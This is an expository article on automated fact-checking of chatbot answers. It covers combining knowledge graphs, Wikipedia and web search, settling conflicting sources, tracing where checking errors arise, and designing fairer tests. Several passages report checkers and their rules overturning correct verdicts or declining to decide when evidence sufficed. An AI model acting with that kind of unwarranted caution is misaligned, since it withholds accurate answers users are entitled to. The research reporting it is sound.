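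Fallback may not give the user an answer any sooner. Pooling can search both sources at the same time, while fallback has to wait for the graph's result before searching the web. If the graph takes one second and the web takes four, pooling needs four seconds for every claim. Fallback needs one second for the 77% of claims that don't need the web and five for the rest, an average of 1.9. But a chatbot's answer may contain 20 claims, and the check is complete only when the slowest one is done. Even if the system checks them all at once, the chance that none of the 20 needs the web is 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%, assuming that the claims are independent. With fallback, the user would therefore almost always wait five seconds, one second longer than with pooling.

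The saving also disappears if the first source takes many queries or model calls to search. Gong's graph search can take dozens of both for one claim. SHARP averaged 9.8 steps and about 23,000 input tokens for each triple from FB15K-237, at a cost of $0.011. For Wikidata5M, it averaged 6.6 steps and cost $0.006. FLEEK sends every question to both the graph and the web, so its stopping rule saves no searches.

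Ma and colleagues report that SHARP took an average of 1.86 seconds per triple on FB15K-237 with 50 checks running in parallel. If all 50 were busy throughout, a single check took about a minute and a half. That would be acceptable for auditing a database overnight but too slow for someone waiting for a chatbot's answer.

Repeated searching takes more model calls, even with a single source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports about one call per claim for a single search and 2.3 to 4.6 for versions that could search again.

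Simple rules can reduce the need for language-model calls. CiteTracer settled 61.7% of its references without a language model, using ordinary code to compare fields such as title and year. It still processed only about one reference every two seconds, mostly because it had to wait for outside services. Sending requests to eight academic databases at once can also exceed their usage limits. Some databases may then refuse the request and return nothing, which the checker could mistake for missing evidence.

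When a claim is about a user's file, automatic fallback can also leak private facts. If a bad scan makes the end date in the utility's contract unreadable, a checker without instructions to stop at the file will put the claim into a web search, which has almost no chance of finding the answer.

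## What should a checker do when its sources disagree?

Two sources can give opposite answers and both be right if they date from different times. Zhao and colleagues introduce MEDICO with the example claim that Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of 16 countries. A copy of Wikipedia from early 2021 would confirm this. Barbados became a republic that November, which left 15 countries, and the Queen died in September 2022, so current pages refute the claim. The 2021 copy is only an illustration, since MEDICO's own copy dates from January 2023, after her death.

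### Apparent and real conflicts

The two sources in this example describe different dates. The claim uses "is", so the checker should follow the current page and refute the claim. If the claim were that she was head of state of 16 countries in early 2021, the old copy would support it and the current page would not contradict it.

Sources can also seem to disagree because they describe different things with similar names. One page may list 40 employees for Tarnbeck Pumps, while another lists 300 for its parent company, Tarnbeck Group. Entity linking should catch this before the judge compares the numbers.

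Different definitions cause a third kind of apparent conflict. In MEDICO's demonstration, the question is who heads the Commonwealth, but the answer being checked is about the "Commonwealth realm". The Commonwealth is an association of 56 countries, while the realms are the 15 that share the British monarch. A page listing 56 countries and a page listing 15 may both be correct. Different wording can also look like a conflict, so a checker has to treat "NYC" and "New York City" as the same answer.

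The remaining disagreements are plain contradictions, where two sources make incompatible statements about the same thing at the same time. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The Iranian news agency Mehr reported this, and the BBC contradicted it. A single source can also contradict itself. *MAGIC* (2025) mentions a set of test questions built from the tags that mark contradictions in Wikipedia.

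### How often search results conflict

Ge and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT to study such cases. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 then classified each page as supporting or refuting the claim. It did this once from the web address alone, once from the text and once after writing out its reasoning, and the majority answer became the page's label.

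For 611 claims, or 19%, GPT-4 labelled at least one page as supporting the claim and at least one as refuting it. Human annotators then read one page of each kind for each of these claims and confirmed a conflict for 287, or 9% of the original claims. GPT-4 therefore seems to flag many conflicts that people do not. Conflicts are probably even less common for ordinary chatbot answers, because fact-checkers choose claims that people are arguing about.

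### Counting votes

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to count. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, describe a tool that searches the web for each claim in a text and shows the user every piece of evidence with a verdict. It scores a sentence or a whole text as follows:

credibility = supporting pieces of evidence / all pieces of evidence

The tool colours a sentence green if its score is 0.6 or higher, orange from 0.3 up to 0.6, and red below 0.3. If four old pages name Paul Derry as Tarnbeck's chief executive and one news report names Nadia Okoye, the false claim that Derry is chief executive scores 0.8 and turns green.

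The formula also counts irrelevant pages as if they contradicted the claim. A claim with one supporting page and two irrelevant ones scores 0.33, the same as a claim with one supporting page and two that contradict it. Users can partly correct this by unticking individual pages or whole categories, such as blogs and social media, which updates the score.

The tool reached F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.87 at finding sentences with errors in answers from two older chatbots. This was not a test of majority voting, because Boonsanong and colleagues used three pieces of evidence per claim and flagged a sentence only if its score was below 0.3. A sentence with one claim therefore passed even if only one of the three supported it.

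Ge and colleagues tested majority voting with three small models that judged five paragraphs one at a time. The vote was right on about 80% of the 611 claims and 83% of the 287 whose labels people had confirmed. But most of the claims are false, so answering "no" every time would have scored almost as well, at 79.5% and 82.2%. Perhaps the "no" votes nearly always win because a single paragraph rarely confirms a whole claim.

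### When agreement is only copying

Counting also requires the sources to be independent, and Wikipedia, Wikidata and the wider web often are not. Many Wikidata statements come from Wikipedia, some Wikipedia infoboxes are filled from Wikidata, and many websites reuse both.

Suppose two sources are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no claims. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They agree on 82% of claims and are wrong on only 1.2% of those (0.01/0.82). If the second source copies everything from the first, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time, so checking the second source adds nothing.

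| Second source (invented) | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Copies half its entries | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| Copies everything | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Copying makes sources look more reliable because it removes disagreements that would have exposed errors. Shared errors can reveal copying, though. Two independent sources seldom contain the same mistake about a date or a name, so if both give the same birth year and it is known to be wrong, one probably copied from the other.

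*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that tries to measure how independent sources are of one another. It checks whether two documents share authors or institutions and how closely citations link them. It then rates each source's independence as high, medium or low and gives less weight to sources that overlap. When one document cites another, the system also opens the cited document to check whether it makes the point attributed to it.

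These signals suit research papers better than web pages, which often have no named author or citations. On the web, a checker could look for identical wording and links to a common original, then count each group of copies as one vote. This would also reduce the influence of planted pages, since one person can publish dozens of them.

### Preferring the newest source

Following the most recent source would settle the Queen's case and Derry's. This rule is sensible for facts that change, as long as the claim is about the present.

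Preferring the newest source works poorly for facts that don't change. A new web page that gives a different birthplace for Marie Curie is more likely to be wrong than a biography written decades ago. Page dates can also be misleading, because a website may put today's date on an old article. None of the conflict experiments described here, including those by Ge and colleagues, compared this rule with the alternatives, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

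### Rating the sources

Ranking sources by authority means judging who is in the best position to know. As with users' files, that depends on the claim, so no single ranking always works. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own ratings, which give each publisher one level of reliability for all topics.

People are not very good at rating publishers either. The CONFACT annotators scored each source from 1 to 5 and rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. According to the paper's appendix, journalists had rated about 30% of these sources unreliable. The comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, because more than a third of their ratings were neutral. The journalists' ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which may itself be biased.

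Ge and colleagues then used those expert ratings in three ways. *Filtering* removes pages from publishers with low credibility before the checker chooses its evidence. *Weighting* keeps every page but adds credibility to relevance when it ranks the paragraphs:

score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility

If relevance and credibility both run from 0 to 1, and a source's score is its relevance plus 0.8 times its credibility, a less useful source can rank higher. A blog post that addresses the claim directly might have a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3, for a score of 1.14. A respected newspaper's article on a loosely related subject might have a relevance of 0.4 and a credibility of 0.95, for a score of 1.16. The newspaper article ranks higher even though it may not settle the claim. Multiplying the two measures would still favor the newspaper article, by 0.38 to 0.27, unless its relevance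 were below about 0.28.

The third method, *adding source background*, gives the judge each paragraph with a description of its publisher, including the publisher's record of accuracy and bias. It does not change the choice of evidence. The table gives macro-F1 on the 287 claims where people confirmed a conflict.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
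| Direct answer, no source information | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Filtering | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Weighting | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Source background | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no source information | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with source background | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Filtering made almost no difference, and weighting lowered every score. A version of weighting that rounded credibility to 0 or 1 also did worse than using no ratings. Source background helped all three models, by 0.3 to 2.7 points when they answered directly and by 0.6 to 4.4 points when they reasoned first. The judge can presumably use the description to decide between two paragraphs that both address the claim, whereas a formula ranks them before the judge reads them.

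These gains are modest, and with 287 claims, a few changed verdicts could account for many of them. The paper's text reports a ten-point improvement in F1 for Llama 3.1 on the larger set of 611 claims, but its table shows a gain of about three points over the same prompt without background.

Many publishers have no expert rating, so Ge and colleagues also had a language model describe each publisher using 42 web searches. Adding these descriptions to the expert ratings brought no clear benefit. In one error, the model described the blog Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the judge followed the blog instead of the fact-checking charity Full Fact on whether Britain's deficit had come down. In other cases, three unreliable pages outweighed one authoritative page even though the judge had been given the publishers' backgrounds.

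### Text against triples

When a Wikipedia passage contradicts a knowledge-graph triple, a checker can't use reputation to choose between them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested which kind of evidence models rely on. They took questions with known answers and gave 12 models a set of triples and a set of passages for each. For some questions they replaced the answer in the triples with a plausible wrong one, and for others they had GPT-4o write a false Wikipedia-style passage. They warned the models in the prompt that the evidence might conflict.

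The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right answer to 802 questions that either source could settle alone.

| Model | No conflict | False triples | False passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

False triples harmed every model in the table more than false passages did. The models apparently give more weight to a short, definite statement than to a paragraph. This could be a problem for systems such as Gong's WKGFC, which treats graph facts as more precise than web evidence.

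The test is harsh, however. If one source gives New York and the other gives Los Angeles, nothing in the evidence shows which is right, so a model can only rely on memory or guess. Reporting both answers would often be the best response, but the exact-match score counts it as a failure. GPT-4o gave both cities when asked where Richard Nixon died. When told to reason step by step, it wrongly chose Los Angeles because the passage had more detail than the triple.

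Zhao, Zhu and colleagues propose a two-stage prompt in which the model first lists every candidate answer with an explanation, without judging any of them, and then chooses. This raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% with false triples, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% with false passages. The prompt made GPT-4o treat the two kinds of evidence more evenly, but only slightly improved its overall ability to tell which was false. It helped more on questions that needed both sources, raising GPT-4o's score in both conditions.

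### Telling a contradiction from silence

A checker can report a conflict only if it can distinguish disagreement between sources from a lack of evidence, which MEDICO's single likelihoods don't allow. Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, makes this distinction by giving each source three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty.

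Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, calculate the three numbers from the amount of evidence on each side. With two possible answers, the calculation is:

belief in an answer = evidence for it / (all evidence + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (all evidence + 2)

If a source has 16 units of evidence for a claim and 2 against, adding a fixed 2 units for uncertainty brings the total to 20. Belief in "true" is then 0.8, belief in "false" is 0.1 and uncertainty is 0.1. With hardly any evidence, uncertainty is close to 1.

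The conflict score κ then multiplies the beliefs that oppose each other:

κ = true₁ × false₂ + false₁ × true₂

Suppose an old Wikipedia page strongly supports the claim that Derry runs Tarnbeck, with the three numbers just given. In the first case, a news report contradicts the claim. In the second, the web search finds only a page about pump maintenance.

| Second source (invented) | True | False | Uncertain | Conflict with Wikipedia |
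|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report naming Okoye | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65 |
| Page about pump maintenance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

The silent page produces almost no conflict because the conflict score is calculated by multiplying beliefs, and that page gives little belief to either name. A third page with equally strong evidence for both names would have beliefs of 0.45 and 0.45, and its conflict score would be 0.41. If each page were reduced to a single likelihood, both this page and the silent one would get 0.5.

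ERA uses the formula for a slightly different purpose. Its two sources are the model's memory and the retrieved passages, and its answers are "supported" and "unsupported", where "unsupported" means the passages lack the answer. A passage that ERA classifies as useless with high confidence can therefore add to the conflict. To separate contradiction from missing evidence, a fact-checker has to use "true" and "false" instead, as in the table.

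Shin and colleagues use the score in training, giving more weight to examples with high conflict and confident evidence. They want the model to answer when it has good evidence and decline otherwise. They measured this with the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for declining. Their method, ERA, reached 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, both about eight points above the best competing method.

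### From a conflict score to an answer

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use the same theory while a system is running. A small model reads five retrieved passages and assigns evidence to each candidate answer. The system combines the passages one after another, moves 60% of any conflict into uncertainty, and chooses a response:

uncertainty₁₂ = uncertainty₁ × uncertainty₂ + 0.6 × κ

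- **Below 0.35**, it answers directly.
- **From 0.35 to 0.65**, it explains that the sources disagree.
- **At 0.65 or above**, it declines to give a definite answer.

For Wikipedia and the contradicting news report, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.40, so the system reports the disagreement. For Wikipedia and the silent page, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.045 ≈ 0.12, so the system answers "Derry". If both sources were silent, uncertainty would be about 0.81 and the system would decline to answer.

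Combining passages in sequence has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss. The order in which the system reads the passages can change its response, even though the evidence is the same. Suppose two old pages name Derry and one report names Okoye, all with the same strength as before. If the system reads both old pages first, the final uncertainty is 0.43, and it flags the disagreement. If it reads the report between the two old pages, the uncertainty is 0.20, and it answers "Derry".

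Hossain and colleagues ran their main test on a difficult part of CRAG, a set of questions that comes with web pages and knowledge-graph data. They compared their system with one that just answers from the retrieved passages and with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages and takes corrective action if they seem unreliable.

| System | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted statement | Conflicts properly reported | Responses that declined |
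|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

The middle column, which the paper labels "conflict resolution", gives a response credit for describing the disagreement, not for identifying which source is right. Almost half of the conflicts still went unreported or were poorly explained. The results also combine web and graph evidence, so they don't show whether the system handles a conflict between a passage and a triple better than one between two passages.

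Much of the fall in false statements comes from EvidentialRAG declining to answer more often. Assuming that no refusal contained a false statement, about 60% of Corrective RAG's answers did, compared with 57% of EvidentialRAG's. But declining is often the right response to contradictory evidence, and EvidentialRAG wasn't overcautious on MuSiQue, a set of questions without built-in conflicts. It declined 5.2% of the time there, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG.

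The thresholds need more testing. At the higher settings of 0.50 and 0.80, the share of responses with a false statement fell to 32.1%, and the system declined less often. The paper doesn't explain these results, even though raising the thresholds should produce more direct answers and therefore more errors.

### Showing the disagreement to the user

Biswas and Uzuner take a simpler approach and show how confident the judge is in the verdict it reaches from each source. For every claim, the judge gives one verdict from Wikipedia, one from PubMed and one from Google, and the system records the logarithm of each verdict's probability. A probability of 0.9 becomes −0.11, and 0.5 becomes −0.69. Confidence was highest when all three verdicts matched and lowest when all three differed.

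The paper treats similar confidence across sources as a sign of agreement, which can be badly wrong. The judge could be 90% sure from Wikipedia that a claim is true and 90% sure from Google that it is false, so the user needs to see the verdicts as well as the confidence scores. High confidence also doesn't show that a verdict is correct, and the sources may have copied one another.

A useful report would name each source, give its date and quote the deciding words. For the claim about the Queen, the checker can explain the conflict and still return "refuted", because the old page and the current one describe different years. For Pogba, it can report that Mehr and the BBC disagree and that the BBC has the better record. If the checker has no reason to prefer either source, the verdict should be "not enough information", and the report should show both statements so that the user doesn't mistake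 a dispute for a failed search.

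## When a check fails, was evidence missing or misread?

A check can fail even when the search finds the right evidence. Suppose a checker returns "not enough information" for the end date of the utility's contract with Tarnbeck Pumps, although the date is correct. The search may have missed the clause, the reranker may have left it out of the few passages the judge reads, or the judge may have misread it. It is also possible that the judge reached the right verdict and a later rule overturned it.

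Adding sources directly fixes only the first of these errors. It can make the second more likely, because the system then has to pick the same small number of passages from a larger pool. The accuracy of the final verdicts doesn't show which error occurred, so a developer has to record what happened at each step.

### A claim the judge read correctly

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* follows the evidence through each step. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and marked the sentence as refuting it, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A program then looked for a passage that backed this verdict, found none and changed the result to "not enough information".

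The judge already had the evidence and had read it correctly, so another source would not have helped. The same error occurred in five of the 293 claims tested. In all five, the program could have corrected the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages.

### Small stores and full collections

One small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. It checked every claim against a small collection and a full one, reading at most eight passages each time. The small collections held only evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a separate set of questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents.

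The main method ranked passages once by shared words and once by vector similarity. It then scored each passage by adding 1/(60 + r) for each ranking it appeared in, where r is its position counted from zero. A passage ranked first in one and third in the other scored 1/60 + 1/62, or 0.033, while a passage ranked first in one and missing from the other scored 1/60, or 0.017. A reranker then chose the passages for the judge.

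With the small stores, one search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the checker still got 62 of the 228 wrong.

| Errors on claims with annotated evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
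| Judge had complete evidence, verdict still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the full collections, accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC, to 36%. Missing evidence was now the most common problem. The number of errors on claims with evidence rose only on AVeriTeC and stayed at 27 on the two Wikipedia datasets.

Almost all the Wikipedia loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". For 39 of these 65 claims, the small store had nothing on the subject, and the judge correctly declined to decide on 38. With the full Wikipedia, which has pages on those subjects, the judge gave a definite verdict on 48 of the 65. Nobody checked whether the pages justified these verdicts, so some of them may be better than the labels.

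The AVeriTeC figures also need care because "complete evidence" meant different things in the two settings. In the small stores, it meant the annotators' own answers, which they wrote with the verdict in view. In the full collections, it meant at least one passage from every page they had cited, which might not be the passage that mattered. On the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the collection, the number right still fell from 26 to 13. On the 60 claims with a cited page missing, the checker got 23 right, presumably from other pages or the model's memory, so a missing page doesn't prove that missing evidence caused an error.

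### Who decided there was not enough information?

In the small-store test, the program returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. It reached no verdict on 15 of those and a definite verdict on the other 18, but the program's rules overturned those 18 verdicts.

The judge seems to have required more explicit proof than the annotators did. It did not count a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as proof that the film isn't horror. It also did not mark several claims as refuted even though the evidence traced them to satirical or fabricated news sites, because the passages did not discuss the alleged event itself. In another case it had two counts but did not divide one by the other to check a percentage. These readings are tentative because the language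 model Claude proposed the categories and no independent person confirmed them.

The rules were meant to stop the checker from giving a verdict it couldn't trace to a passage. The most damaging rule required a second review of any claim that reported what someone had said, and it identified such claims by their verbs. It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook the noun "states" for a verb. The second review blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right.

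Across all 293 claims, the rules removed ten correct verdicts and turned five wrong ones into a correct "not enough information". On AVeriTeC they lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% a checker would get by calling every claim refuted. Without the record of verdicts before and after the rules, the judge would have seemed too cautious.

### More searching and other judges

The researchers also tested three ways of letting the model search again. The first checked after each search whether there was enough evidence. The second planned up to three questions and searched for each. The third was an agent that chose its own search methods and could run up to six searches. With the full collections, the first two changed accuracy by −2 to +3 points. The agent gained 4 points on FEVER and 6 on AVeriTeC but lost 5 on FEVER 2.0, and it needed eight to eleven model calls per claim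 instead of about one.

Differences of this size may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the plain search, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims, although it had received the same text for all but one. In a later run that reduced this variation, asking whether the evidence was enough raised the score by one to four points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the plain search 55.7%. None of the methods came close to recovering the accuracy lost with the full collections, though a larger model might plan its searches better.

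Before these experiments, the researchers gave ten judges, including the model from the main test, the same evidence for the 293 claims. The researchers used an earlier prompt and had not yet added the review of reported statements. After the other rules were applied, every judge left some of the 215 supported or refuted claims undecided, from 17 for the model from the main test to 82 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The ten judges had 476 undecided results in total. The judges themselves declined to give a verdict in 391 of these, and rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 85. For 26 claims, at least seven of the ten checks ended undecided.

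Some of that caution may have been right, because the researchers hadn't confirmed that this set of evidence was complete. The contradictions are clearer errors. In 27 cases across eight judges, the verdict contradicted every passage the judge had marked with confidence, as with Labor Day.

### Do stronger models know when evidence is enough?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call evidence sufficient if it gives a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the evidence sufficient, because it indicates that Paris is the one in France. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, correctly judged whether evidence was sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

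Models are better at recognising that evidence is missing when asked about it than at declining to answer because of it. The larger models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually answered well when the evidence was sufficient but often gave wrong answers when it wasn't. Smaller models made mistakes or declined even with sufficient evidence. Retrieved text also made models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Part of that drop is desirable, since the text often contained the answer.

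Evidence that nearly answers the question is especially risky. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that contained nothing about the fact in question with pages that gave only a broader category. On average, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer 28.5 points more often when given a page with nothing about the fact than when given no page. When the page gave the broader category, the increase was only 14.7 points, and many of the extra answers were wrong.

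In a newer experiment, the larger model was more cautious. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the Labor Day example, gave judges 300 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got 186 right and the 27-billion-parameter version got 156. The larger model was right slightly more often when it decided (81% compared with 75%), but it decided on only 146 claims, compared with 203 for the smaller model.

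One claim was that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentences but did not include the men's names. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, and the larger one answered "not enough information". The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it better.

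The researchers then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The smaller model still decided on 43 claims and the larger one on 21. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates the ability to tell the two situations apart from a general reluctance to decide:

d′ = z(share decided with the evidence) − z(share decided without it)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The result is 1.52 for the smaller model and 1.44 for the larger one, so they were about equally good at detecting that the evidence was missing. The comparison is rough because some verdicts without the evidence were correct, perhaps from memory. The researchers had also developed the prompt with the smaller model and switched off step-by-step reasoning, which may have worsened the larger one's performance.

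In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same prompt with three kinds of evidence. It did well with good evidence and badly with poor evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

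The 38.1% probably doesn't mean that the model misread its evidence. If the search returned nothing useful, "not enough information" was a sensible verdict, but the test counted it as wrong whenever the annotators had settled the claim. The 81% without evidence is also suspect, because AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks and the model may have learned many of the answers in training. Giving it the annotators' evidence produced only four more correct verdicts.

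These results fit the table of errors above. Once a system has good evidence, its remaining mistakes come from misreading that evidence or from rules applied later, but in a large collection, retrieval often misses it. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found the same gap between retrieved and reference evidence for biomedical claims. Evidence retrieved from PubMed raised language models' average score from 0.331 to 0.343, while reference evidence raised it to 0.648.

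Training can make a model's confidence a better guide to whether it has enough evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to match their confidence to how often they were right with the evidence available. This lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, by up to 60%. The researchers tested this training on medical diagnosis and on questions that combine several facts, so its value for checking claims is still uncertain. A checker could use this confidence to decide when to consult another source.

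### Tests favour the source behind them

Even a perfect record of errors can mislead if the test suits one source better than the others. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, 2021) tested one checker and changed only the source it searched. The table gives the checker's accuracy on four of the paper's six sets of claims.

| Source | FEVER | SciFact | Search-engine queries | Fool Me Twice |
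|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 74% | 39% | 38% | 24% |
| Scientific abstracts | 47% | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| *New York Times* | 55% | 39% | 36% | 16% |
| Google snippets | 72% | 50% | 61% | 40% |
| All four | 75% | 59% | 54% | 41% |

Wikipedia was the best source on FEVER, which comes from Wikipedia, and scientific abstracts were best on SciFact, which comes from scientific papers. The checker was also trained on FEVER, which gave Wikipedia a further advantage on that dataset. Pooling all four sources never beat the best single source by more than two points, and it lost seven points on claims based on search-engine queries.

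However, the source that claims were written from isn't always the best one for checking them. Players of an online game wrote the Fool Me Twice claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to check, and Google did much better on them than a stored copy of Wikipedia. That copy held only the introductions of articles, so it may have lacked some of the evidence.

The tests in the most relevant experiments on combining sources have similar biases:

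| Test | Where its claims or questions come from | What that favours |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia | Wikipedia, and DBpedia's stored summaries of its articles |
| HaluEval | Questions from HotpotQA, a dataset built on Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| FactKG | Triples in DBpedia | DBpedia |
| AVeriTeC | Articles by fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the web | Web search |

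Wikipedia's lead over the web and Wikidata in MEDICO's test is therefore weak evidence of which source would settle most claims in a chatbot's answers. Similarly, the graph Gong's agent used suited FEVER much better than AVeriTeC, because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which covers many of the same subjects as Wikidata. None of the four tests includes a user's private files, so we can't tell from them what files add.

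The scoring can be biased as well. In AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, a verdict counted only if the checker's evidence covered enough of the facts in the annotators' evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). This rule prevents lucky guesses from earning credit, but it could also penalise a checker that found different, equally good evidence in a knowledge graph.

### Removing one source at a time

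A fairer test would start with answers that current models have given to real users, including answers about uploaded files. Some of the questions would have to come from people who agreed to share their files. The researchers would split the answers into claims and draw a random sample, without first limiting the subjects to those with a Wikipedia page or a Wikidata entry. The answers should be recent enough that the judge can't have memorised published checks of them.

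Annotators would then search all four sources for every claim and record which of them could settle it on the date of the answer. If they used only one source, its gaps would become part of the labels. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labels can inherit the gaps and delays of the databases behind them. The sample also needs unsettled claims for which the sources hold related material, because the judge often got these wrong in the small-store test. It was wrong on 15 of the 26 unsettled claims for which the store held sentences about a related claim, but rarely when the store had nothing on the subject.

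The checker would run with all four sources and then with each one removed. The judge should read the same number of passages every time, so that the result doesn't depend on how much text it gets. SHARP's researchers removed groups of sources in this way, but their claims were triples that a program had altered. Removal alone also undervalues sources that overlap. Suppose that, of 100 claims:

- web search, Wikipedia and the knowledge graph can all settle 30
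- web search and Wikipedia can settle 20
- web search alone can settle 15
- the user's file alone can settle 15
- the knowledge graph alone can settle 2
- no source can settle 18

| Source (invented) | Claims it can settle | Claims lost if removed | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Knowledge graph | 32 | 2 | 12 |
| User's file | 15 | 15 | 15 |

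Wikipedia can settle half the claims, but removing it here loses none of them, because the web can settle the same ones. The last column gives each source's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each claim's credit is split equally among the sources that can settle it, so the column adds up to the 82 claims that can be settled. To calculate the Shapley value for actual verdicts, which an extra source can also make worse, the researchers would have to run all 16 combinations of the four sources.

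For each claim, the test would record whether the deciding evidence was in a source, whether the search found it and whether it reached the judge. It would also record the judge's verdict before and after applying any rules. Usmanova and colleagues recommend another run in which the judge receives the annotators' evidence directly, which shows how much the verdicts could improve with better search. A run without that evidence, like the one by Pavlíček and colleagues, would show how often the judge decides anyway.

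The sample would have to be large, because the expected differences are small. If c is the share of claims on which exactly one of two versions is right, and n is the number of claims, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about:

2.8 × √(c/n)

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 claims and c at 0.23, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 7.8 points, in line with the figures Pavlíček and colleagues report for their comparisons. Detecting a two-point gain with c at 0.10 would take about 1,960 independent claims. Claims from the same answer are often right or wrong together, so the test would need more than that. It would also need repeated runs to measure how often the judge changes its verdict on identical evidence.
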